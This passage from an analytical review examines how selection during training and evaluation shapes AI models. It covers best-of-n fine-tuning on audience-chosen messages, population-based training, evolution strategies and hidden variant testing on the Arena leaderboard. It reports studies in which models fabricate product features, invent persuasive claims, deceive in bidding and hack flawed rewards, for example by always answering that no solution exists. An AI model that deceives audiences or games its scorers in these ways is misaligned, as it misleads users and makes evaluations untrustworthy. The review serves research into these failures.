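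To validate the probes, El and Zou compared them with human labels on 20 examples each, half positive and half negative. The misrepresentation probe caught 8 of 10 positive cases and wrongly flagged none of the 10 negative ones. The unsafe encouragement probe caught 6 of 10 positive cases. Ten negative examples are too few for harms this rare. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches would probably pass such a test, and its errors could still account for all of Qwen's starting rate of 0.91%.

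The paper's error estimates come from running each probe three times, so they do not cover variation between training runs or batches of messages. Of the ten changes under winners-only training, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance if the messages from before and after training are treated as independent samples. A test that paired messages about the same item might detect more changes.

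A second set of experiments, with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, also shows how noisy the measurements are. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, yet Qwen's starting rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. These gaps are as large as several of the effects in the table.

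With this second audience, winners-only training raised every win rate, but five of the ten harms rose and five fell. Populism and misrepresentation increased in both models. Qwen's social media disinformation fell from 2.70% to 2.38%, but rose to 4.79% when training included the comments. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

### What a choice between two can do

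A model that only imitates best-of-2 winners can at most double how often a behaviour occurs. If posts with invented figures always won, their share of Qwen's social media posts would rise from 1.66% to 3.3%, slightly less than the 3.97% El and Zou measured. The difference could be chance, or Qwen may have learned something more general from the winners, such as adding a striking detail wherever it can.

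To produce the rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation, misleading pitches would have to beat honest ones about 79% of the time. Model audiences may well be that easy to fool. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a choice between an honest product listing and the same listing with invented features added. With one invented feature, the most sceptical model chose the padded listing 80% of the time.

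Polling 20 voters also makes selection stricter than "one of two" suggests. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of preferring the misleading message, a majority will prefer it about 81% of the time, with ties split evenly. Developers can therefore select more strictly for what an audience likes by polling more people, without generating more candidates.

The Qwen social media result is reasonable evidence that a misdirected reward can spread invented claims even under gentle selection, which counts against treating gentle selection as a sufficient safeguard. El and Zou never varied the number of candidates, so the result doesn't show whether steeper selection would be worse. They also did not train a model on a randomly chosen message from each pair, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning on the model's own text, as it apparently did in Africa and Mani's experiments.

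### Results with real audiences

Simulated audiences may reward different things from real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites earlier findings that simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting a headline and that simulated customers voice only half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much British adults changed their opinions after discussing politics with a model. In one experiment, a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no reliable effect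 on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.89 points. Many of the earlier conversations involved the stronger GPT-4o, so Llama may have picked up some of that model's accuracy.

That result shows that training on winning messages need not spread falsehood, even when the audience chooses for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasive replies contained more factual claims, true or false. When they told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In their data, inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making more claims. El and Zou's sales example, in which a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material, fits this pattern.

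Rewards learned from real popularity can do similar harm. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict which Reddit comments would get votes, then used it to train other models by reinforcement learning. Truthfulness fell in every condition, including when the training conversations did not come from Reddit, but toxicity also fell when the conversations came from a curated set.

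### Stronger competition and longer training

Some of the 2026 follow-ups vary competitive pressure without training the models. Yang and colleagues had models write listings for merchants and varied how many products the merchants had in common with their rivals. Fabrication was negligible when the products differed and rose sharply when merchants sold the same things. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, a 2025 study, four debating models boasted and used inflammatory language mainly when the prompt told them they were competing. A further comparison used ten models, but it changed which models took part as well as how many.

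Competition can also produce deception without any selection on past success. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined emails between models running rival vending-machine businesses, usually four at a time. They classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times higher when the sender was short of stock. Researchers testing selection intensity would have to hold such pressures constant, or they might mistake a model's response to its rivals for an effect of training.

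Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let models revise their written strategies after competing for a contract. In the setting that permitted deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% and its messages became more deceptive. But there were always two bidders, and the models deceived in more than 80% of sessions before any revision.

The closest follow-up to El and Zou's training experiment uses reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for convincing a simulated juror. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Training against a neutral juror led to less fabrication. False claims and pressure tactics were among the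 strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were logical arguments, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

Changing the reward helped in both settings. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each misaligned strategy, the number of such strategies per case fell by more than half. Persuasion still improved by about a quarter, though much less than without the penalty. Yang and colleagues made fabrication reduce merchants' future sales and prompted merchants to reflect whenever their reputation fell. In the two models that fabricated most, the share of added product features that were false dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points. Neither intervention reduced the number of competitors.

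### An experiment that varies the number of candidates

A test of selection intensity needs to vary how many candidate messages compete to enter the training set, and none of these studies does. Such an experiment could generate 16 messages for each item and train separate models on the audience's favourite among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. The single-candidate model would be the missing control. All the models would need the same items, number of training examples and audience. Comparing one round of best-of-16 with four rounds of best-of-2 would separate the effect of stronger selection in a single round from the effect of repeated selection.

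The two explanations of El and Zou's results differ greatly in what they predict for 16 candidates. If misleading pitches always win, one round would raise their share from 0.91% to 13.6%. If they win no more often than honest ones, their share would stay at 0.91% however many candidates compete. Steep selection would therefore make a small bias in the audience much easier to detect. With best-of-2, an experimenter would need about 6,700 test messages per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.9% to 1.4%.

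The experimenters would also need to measure how often false messages win at each level of audience approval, and have human fact-checkers compare every claim with its source. They should repeat the training several times and compare models at equal win rates, since a model trained under stronger selection may be more deceptive only because it has become better at pleasing the audience. Counting the distinct arguments in the messages would test whether selection narrows the range of arguments, which El and Zou did not measure.

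## Population-based training and population search

Whereas fine-tuning on winning answers changes one model at a time, population-based training selects among whole models while they are still learning. This selection relies on scores taken long before training ends, which may be a poor guide to how well a model will eventually do.

### How the algorithm works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), all at DeepMind, introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted to automate the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that govern training but that training itself does not adjust. The best-known is the learning rate, which sets how large a change the model makes at each step. The usual version of the algorithm has four steps:

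1. Train every model in the population for a fixed number of steps, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. Score the models and rank them.
3. Replace the bottom quarter with copies of models from the top quarter, including their hyperparameters.
4. Alter the copied hyperparameters slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.25, and return to step 1.

Replacing the bottom quarter of a population with copies of the top quarter is mild selection in any one round. If the scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean and the top quarter 1.27 above it. The replacement therefore lifts a quarter of the population by an average of 2.54 standard deviations, which raises the overall average by 0.64. Best-of-2 raises it by 0.56, as does the 2017 version, which replaced the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth.

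The method selects weakly in each round but compensates by running many rounds. A run of a billion training steps with selection every million steps has a thousand rounds. The gains from each round do not simply add up, because copies resemble each other.

Repeated copying reduces variety even when scores are random. Suppose 32 models receive random scores in every round, and copies of other models replace eight of them each time. About four of the original lines would remain after 20 rounds, and after about 80 rounds on average, all the models would descend from one of the original 32. If some models are better and their copies inherit the advantage, the other lines die out faster. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, every final model descended from a single initial one, although several lines had coexisted for a long time. Models with a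 common ancestor can still differ, since each keeps learning after the copy, but they all start from what that ancestor had learned.

### Small populations and two selection rules

In the 2017 experiments on games, population-based training beat random search, which trains the same number of models with randomly chosen, fixed hyperparameters and keeps the best. With 80 models, population-based training averaged 181% of human level on four Atari games, compared with 147% for random search.

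With only 10 models, population-based training lost to random search on two of the four games. On one of them, Amidar, it scored 1,511 against 1,742, but with 80 models it won by 3,018 to 2,055. Population-based training replaced a fifth of its models each round at both sizes, so the difference cannot come from the steepness of selection. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of 10 or fewer gave more erratic and often poorer results. They explain that the method is greedy and can get stuck when the population is too small to maintain variety. Cantú-Paz described the same danger for genetic algorithms.

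They also compared two selection rules on an image generator. Under truncation, a model in the bottom fifth copies a random model from the top fifth. Under a binary tournament, each model is compared with one random rival and copies the rival if the rival scores higher. They measured performance with the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the pictures are. They selected models on one version of this score and reported another, to avoid overfitting the reported figure. Truncation reached 6.89, the tournament 6.74 and the best hand-tuned baseline 6.45.

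Truncation and tournament selection have the same intensity, 0.56, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of steeper selection. They differ in how much variety they leave. If all models decide at once, truncation eliminates exactly a fifth of them, while the tournament eliminates about 37% on average, because even a fairly good model disappears if it meets a better one and nobody copies it. Truncation did slightly better, but one experiment with a gap of 0.15 can't establish that losing fewer models was the reason. Jaderberg and colleagues call for more work on the choice of rule.

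### Greedy cuts in the learning rate

A high learning rate lets a model move quickly between very different solutions, but also makes it overshoot the best point of each. When the rate drops, the model settles and its score improves at once. Good hand-designed schedules keep the rate high for much of training and lower it later. Population-based training compares models after every short interval, so a model that lowers its rate now beats one that would have gained more by keeping it high for longer. The winner's copies inherit the low rate, and the next round favours whichever copy lowers it further.

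Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs. They trained 50 image classifiers at a time and selected every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes through the photographs. They then trained a new classifier from scratch with the best classifier's learning-rate schedule and tested it on photographs not used for selection. The schedules from population-based training gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

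Population-based training also did worst on the photographs used for scoring, with 75.8% against 80.5% for the hand-tuned schedule, so the population had not overfitted them. The score measured current accuracy well enough, but current accuracy was a poor proxy for final accuracy.

Dalibard and Jaderberg corrected the score by measuring how fast a model improves. They assume that of two networks with equal performance and similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. Their version divides the population into groups, one of which is greedy and selects on current accuracy as before. To score a model in a more patient group, a separate worker copies its weights, trains the copy with the hyperparameters of the next greedier group, and records how quickly accuracy rises. If the copy outperforms the greedier group's best model, the copy's weights replace that model's weights.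 A network can spend a long time at a high learning rate and still benefit from a low one at the end.

With this correction, accuracy rose to 76.5%, practically the same as with the hand-tuned schedule. Within each group, the bottom quarter still copied the top quarter every 2,400 steps. This is good evidence that the score caused the loss in accuracy and that fixing it did not require gentler selection. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the groups had only eight members each and models without a measured improvement rate were exempt from replacement.

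### Selecting every million steps or every fifty million

Waiting longer before each selection is a simpler remedy. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) studied it with simulated robots that learn to move by reinforcement learning. Each method had 32 agents and tuned two hyperparameters, the learning rate and one that encourages exploration. Population-based training selected agents every million steps, a conventional interval, and replaced a quarter of them each time. The table gives the reward of the best agent, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

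| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based training, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Population-based training, 1 billion steps | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
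| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, population-based training led random search by 513 points at 50 million steps. Over the next 950 million steps it gained only 48 points, while random search more than doubled its score and overtook it. A single agent with default hyperparameters reached 4,261 points, more than the best of the 32 agents in the population.

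A population training a humanoid to run can get stuck on a poor gait. The humanoid can earn a good reward by running on one leg, and it has to give up much of that reward before it can learn a better gait. An agent that starts to change its gait will score badly at the next ranking and be removed from the population. In one run, the learning rate collapsed and the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to solutions such as the one-legged gait, which are hard to leave without a lot of exploration.

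Adding agents did not reliably help. On the humanoid, population-based training did worse with 64 agents than with 32, perhaps because a larger population sooner finds a strategy that scores well but can't be improved much further. On Walker2D, even 80 agents were not enough to solve the problem. A more sophisticated method for choosing new hyperparameters also eventually did worse than random search.

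Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception. Population-based training finished only 21 points ahead of random search, a difference of less than 1%. Hopper seems to have posed a different problem, because performance suddenly dropped in many runs. Restoring the best earlier agents every 50 rounds improved the results. The same remedy failed on the humanoid because the stored agents soon all came from the same dead end.

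Doulazmi and colleagues then ran population-based training with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, always replacing a quarter of the agents. The interval made a large difference, with 50 million steps working best on the humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the runs with longer intervals beat random search, so selection during training was useful as long as it was not too frequent.

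Doulazmi and colleagues' own method uses all four intervals at once, with a group of eight agents for each. When a group selects, better agents from other groups can replace those ranked in its third quarter. An agent from a slower group keeps its weights and hyperparameters. An agent from a faster group keeps its weights but takes the hyperparameters of the receiving group's best agent. Slower groups can therefore use what faster groups have learned without inheriting a learning rate that was lowered too early. Results were worse when they let hyperparameters move in both directions, and when they stopped all movement between groups.

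### Copying without tuning

These failures could occur because early selection favours hyperparameters with short-lived benefits, or because repeated copying leaves the agents too similar to find anything better. To isolate the effect of copying, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same default hyperparameters and never changed them, so each round copied only weights. The control group was 32 agents with the same settings and no copying.

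Copying helped on Walker2D and HalfCheetah. Agents with identical settings still differ by luck, and copying spreads the lucky discoveries. On Walker2D, population-based training fell behind the control group only when it also tuned the hyperparameters, so short-sighted tuning is the more likely cause there. On other tasks, it could fall behind even with fixed hyperparameters, which Doulazmi and colleagues take as evidence that copying had destroyed useful variety. They inferred this from the rewards and did not measure how differently the agents behaved.

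Early measurement still has some effects when the hyperparameters are fixed. An agent that quickly learns to run on one leg can displace a slower learner that would have found a better gait.

### Steepness, rounds and delay

Random search selects only once, at the end, when it keeps the best of 32 agents. That is a selection intensity of 2.07 standard deviations if the final scores follow a bell curve. Population-based training makes the same final choice after up to a thousand much gentler rounds. The two methods therefore share their steepest round, but population-based training, which adds the gentle rounds, usually lost to random search over a billion steps. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a steep round does the damage.

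The frequency experiment also held steepness constant, since every version replaced a quarter of the agents. But lengthening the interval from 1 million steps to 50 million gives each agent fifty times as long to train before being judged, and cuts the number of rounds in a billion-step run from 1,000 to 20. The improvement could come from judging later, copying less often, or both.

An experiment could separate these by keeping the number of copies constant. Replacing one agent out of 32 every 6 million steps makes as many replacements as replacing eight every 48 million, but evaluates the agents much sooner. If the two schedules did equally well, that would point to the amount of copying as the factor that matters. A test of steepness would instead fix the interval and vary the share replaced. Doulazmi and colleagues note that this share also affects how long agents survive, but they kept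 it at a quarter to isolate the effect of frequency. The same conflict between quick and lasting gains arises in animal breeding, where researchers have varied steepness directly.

### A theory in which steeper selection helps

In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) analyzed a very large population whose models settle fully between rounds of copying. In their version, the chance of copying a model is proportional to e^(αF), where F is the model's fitness score and α is the selection pressure. If fitness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, one round raises average fitness by α·s standard deviations, so α directly controls the selection intensity.

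Because training settles before each comparison, every hyperparameter setting h has a stable long-run fitness F(h), averaged over the randomness of training. When selection and alteration both act slowly, the density ρ of models with setting h changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = ρ·(F(h) − average F) + (σ²/2)·Δρ

The first term makes settings with above-average fitness more common. The second spreads out the population through random changes of size σ, where Δ measures how ρ curves around h. Mathematical biologists use the same equation, called the replicator–mutator equation, to model populations under selection and mutation.

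Borghi and colleagues proved that the average setting in the population approaches the best one if α is large enough. The proof concerns the version with exponential copying chances, not the simplified equation for slow selection. If the population starts at distance D from the best setting, then at time t the squared distance is at most

e^(−t)·D² + (1 − e^(−t))·ε/2

where ε is any tolerance the developer chooses. A smaller ε may require a larger α. In this theory, then, steep selection is what guarantees success.

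The theorem is consistent with the robot experiments because its conditions exclude the problems that occurred in them. It assumes that models finish learning before they are compared, so a model cannot be selected for a temporary gain from a cut in its learning rate. It also assumes an infinite population, which cannot lose a good setting by accident. The proof requires a single best setting. With several good ones, Borghi and colleagues expect that the population may end up in different places, perhaps with abrupt changes as α varies, but they leave this case to future work.

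They also trained 500 small networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and scored each by its average over several recent attempts. Averaging over more attempts made the scores steadier and progress faster. But an average of past attempts cannot reflect a benefit that has not yet appeared, so it would probably not have helped the humanoid.

### Population-based training of language models

Developers of language models have made little use of population-based training. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tested it on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks that use simulated apps. They trained eight copies of a model by reinforcement learning and compared them with eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

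Xu and colleagues use a more cautious replacement rule than the standard one. A model in the bottom quarter copies a better one only if it trails the best by more than one standard deviation and by more than 5% of the best score. If the gap is smaller but still noticeable, it keeps its weights and only changes its hyperparameters. Among eight models with bell-shaped scores, the two worst usually trail the best by over two standard deviations, so when scores are close together, it is usually the 5% condition that prevents replacement. With a best score of 78%, that condition blocks replacement for gaps below 3.9 percentage points. They chose a strict rule because frequent replacement reduces variety and because their scores were noisy. In one full run, the eight models made 82 replacements, about ten each.

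The table gives accuracy on held-out puzzles near the end of training. "Best" means the model that scored highest on the separate puzzles used for selection.

| Starting hyperparameters | Independent runs: average | Independent runs: best | Copying only: average | Copying only: best | Copying and tuning: average | Copying and tuning: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 75.4% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
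| Poorly tuned | 40.9% | 45.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With well-tuned settings, population-based training mostly replaced weak models with good ones. A developer who needed only one model would have done almost as well by picking the best of eight independent runs. With poor settings, independently trained models improved at first and then collapsed, and population-based training prevented this. It also helped a larger model trained on a mix of tasks, where the best version reached 64.1%, compared with 59.4% for the best independent run.

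In the puzzle run with good settings, the learning rate rose early and fell later rather than simply collapsing. This is encouraging, but the runs had far fewer rounds than the robot experiments and do not show what would happen over a thousand. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the models' answers became more alike. In the larger model's experiment, the spread of accuracy among the eight copies was only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for independent runs, but models with equal accuracy can still solve problems in different ways.

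The results also do not show how the method behaves when the score can be exploited. Xu and colleagues repaired faulty puzzles and the programs that check answers before running the puzzle experiments. Before the repair, a model could earn about half the marks on one type of puzzle by always answering that no solution existed. If the flaw had remained, direct copying could have spread this answer from a model that found it early to the rest of the population.

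### Averaging instead of copying

Evolution strategies create a population of slightly different models by adding random noise to the weights of one original model. They score each version, then move the original's weights towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones. They then discard the versions.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 versions per round. Their update is

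θ ← θ + η·(1/N)·Σ Z_n·ε_n

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and N for the number of versions. ε_n is the noise added to version n, and Z_n is its score in standard deviations above or below the average of the round.

The formula limits the influence of any single winner. If one of 30 versions finds a way to get an enormous score and the other 29 tie, its Z is √29, or about 5.4, no matter how large its lead. Its noise therefore enters the average with a weight of at most 0.18, whereas population-based training would copy the winner in full.

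On Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the method beat every tested reinforcement learning variant on all seven models. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning variant reached 32.5%. The gap was much narrower on the smallest Llama model, where the method scored 16.8% and the best reinforcement learning variant scored 14.5%.

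Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They explain that evolution strategies improve the average score of many randomly varied copies of a model, which is harder to exploit than the score of a single model. An exploit that depends on precise weights would fail in most of the copies and add little to the average.

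This argument is weaker for exploits that survive small changes to the weights. If a scorer overrates long answers, a version of the model that writes longer answers will still do so after a little noise, and averaging will push the model toward longer answers. Evolution strategies should therefore help most against fragile exploits. The experiment also doesn't isolate steepness, because the two methods differ in how they explore, what they average and how they update the weights.

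### Three searches on one set of loophole tasks

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues compared best-of-n, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They built simulations of 32 real sets of regulations as they stood before lawmakers or regulators closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies and was scored on the outcomes, but it was not told to look for loopholes. All three methods could generate the same number of strategies.

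The evolutionary method here changed only the prompt, unlike evolution strategies, which change the model's weights. Best-of-n generated all its strategies in one pass from the unchanged model. A fourth method, iterative prompting, also left the model unchanged but updated the prompt each round to rule out loopholes already found.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of strategies that matched a known loophole |
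|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Another language model judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 cases.

The first strategy that evolutionary search found in each simulation covered 43.4% of the known loopholes on average, almost as many as the 44.4% for reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search then gained only 10 percentage points, while reinforcement learning gained 17. Best-of-n started lower, at 33.8%, but ended level with evolutionary search.

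Repeated training uncovered more loopholes than a single large sample of the same total size. This result fits the earlier finding that many small updates can exploit a score at least as thoroughly as one round of strong selection. But reinforcement learning was the only method that changed the model's weights, and only best-of-n received no information about loopholes already found. The comparison ranks the methods as Liu and colleagues set them up, and cannot separate the effect of selection intensity from these other differences.

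## Choosing which model variant to enter on a leaderboard

Selection can continue after training ends. A company that has built several versions of a model may release the one that does best on a public leaderboard. Hidden selection, in which the company tests the versions privately and publishes only the best result, is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers.

### How votes become ratings

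The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where anyone can compare language models for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The website chooses which models to pair and shows their names only after the vote.

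Simply averaging each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to ratings:

rating = 1000 + 400·log₁₀ θ

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of contests, and a 10-point lead to winning 51.4%. Ratings contain chance error because they come from only a sample of prompts and voters. With n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

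### The 27 private variants

That formula comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which made hidden selection on Arena widely known. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected contests that included anonymous models and asked each model who had trained it. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. They attributed ten models on the main leaderboard to Google and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origins.

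Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they dropped. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 variants and then made one model public, which ranked second.

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any company could enter as many variants as the website had room for. It also pointed out it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Even if every company had the same right to test, some used it much more than others.

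### How much of the gain is luck

If all 27 variants are equally good, their ratings will still differ by chance, and the highest of 27 independent draws lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the average. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the published rating would be about 13 points too high. Users would lose nothing by getting this variant instead of another, but the company would rank above rivals with equally good models.

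Singh and colleagues give much larger figures. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but the simulation they describe adds only about 50 points for 20. Arena's operators objected to an earlier version of this simulation in a note called *Feedback on Figure 7*. That version drew ratings from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, so its result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. The later version simulates votes, but its result still depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

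The operators' more important objection is that the simulation combines gains from luck with gains from voters really preferring a variant. The two can be separated with the same formula used for a reward model with random errors. The table applies this formula to the top-scoring of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, assuming that their true ratings follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true ratings | Lead of the winner over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
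|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 points | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 points | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

As the variants become more different, the total gain from choosing among them grows, but the part due to luck shrinks. The gain that would remain with unlimited votes is a real advantage with voters. Singh and colleagues note that the gain would persist, but they call all of it a bias. The leaderboard's operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

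Their argument works for someone choosing a model to use, because the chosen variant is the one voters like best. It works less well for someone comparing companies. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a company entering the best of its 27 variants can outrank a company whose only entry is better than the first company's average variant.

Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the live Arena leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points each, and Arena replied that the intervals overlapped. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result shows that a second entry can move a company up four places by chance, but it doesn't reveal a fault in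 the ratings.

The other test used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that were both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Each test had only two entries, so neither is much evidence about the effect of entering 27.

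The estimated gain from luck varies with the number of votes. Arena simulated entries with real data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the gain from 27 tries at 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on the evaluation setup. But those figures come from only 4,676 contests in total. The median model on the live leaderboard had 3,464 votes at launch, and with that many votes per model, the gain would be much smaller.

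### Fresh votes and the later rules

The effect of luck also shrinks after release, because the published model receives new votes that played no part in its selection. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 private ones reduces 12.7 points of luck to 7.6, and adding 27,000 reduces it to 1.3. If Arena counted only the new votes, the luck would disappear at once, but the rating would be less precise until enough had arrived.

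In its reply, Arena promised that for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treat the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, however many variants the company tested. Companies that release a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly.

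Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company could test at a time, for example to three. The 2026 rules include neither measure. A company may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. The rules reduce the role of luck in published scores, but companies can still select for what voters like.

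### Steering development towards votes

Private tests can change models if developers use the results to decide what to build next, whereas simply picking a lucky score changes no model. Later variants then inherit what won earlier votes, which breeders would call a response to selection. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies whose models were tested, to help them improve those models, so each test provides training material as well as a score.

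The clearest sign of such steering is Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, adapted to win people's votes. They said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. A reader who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one that had earned it. Arena's statement shows that Meta adapted a model to voters, but not how much of the adaptation came from the 27 private tests.

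Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data can produce this kind of change. They fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena contests and the rest from a company collection of instructions, mathematics and code. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check general ability.

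| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena objected that no people had voted in this experiment, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live rankings, but that correlation was measured on models that developers had not trained in this way.

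The experiment is also weak evidence of harm. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.6 percentage points in the version with the most Arena data, less than in the version with 30% Arena data. A model can learn to write better answers for Arena's users without getting better at multiple-choice questions. The gain was specific to Arena-like prompts, but the experiment can't show whether the model learned to answer those prompts well or only in a style that the judge liked.

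Part of the gain may come from knowing what users ask. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word among those it received in January 2025. Companies with more variants on Arena also see more of the prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

The Decoder quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Optimizing for votes improves models if voters reward accurate and useful answers, but if they also reward length, heavy formatting or flattery, it can make models more appealing without making them more useful.

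*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model to score features such as sentiment and hedging in answers from Arena. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in these scores, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. Models therefore did not differ much in their average tone. But a leaderboard rating averages thousands of votes, so a small, consistent advantage in style could still raise it.

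Arena responds to length and formatting with style control, which it introduced in 2024. The calculation adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ·(style of A − style of B)

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and γ, estimated from all the votes, measures how much a feature such as length helps an answer win. If a model's longer answers give it an average advantage of 0.2 on this scale, style control lowers its rating by about 35 points relative to its rivals, so a company gains less from making its model wordier.

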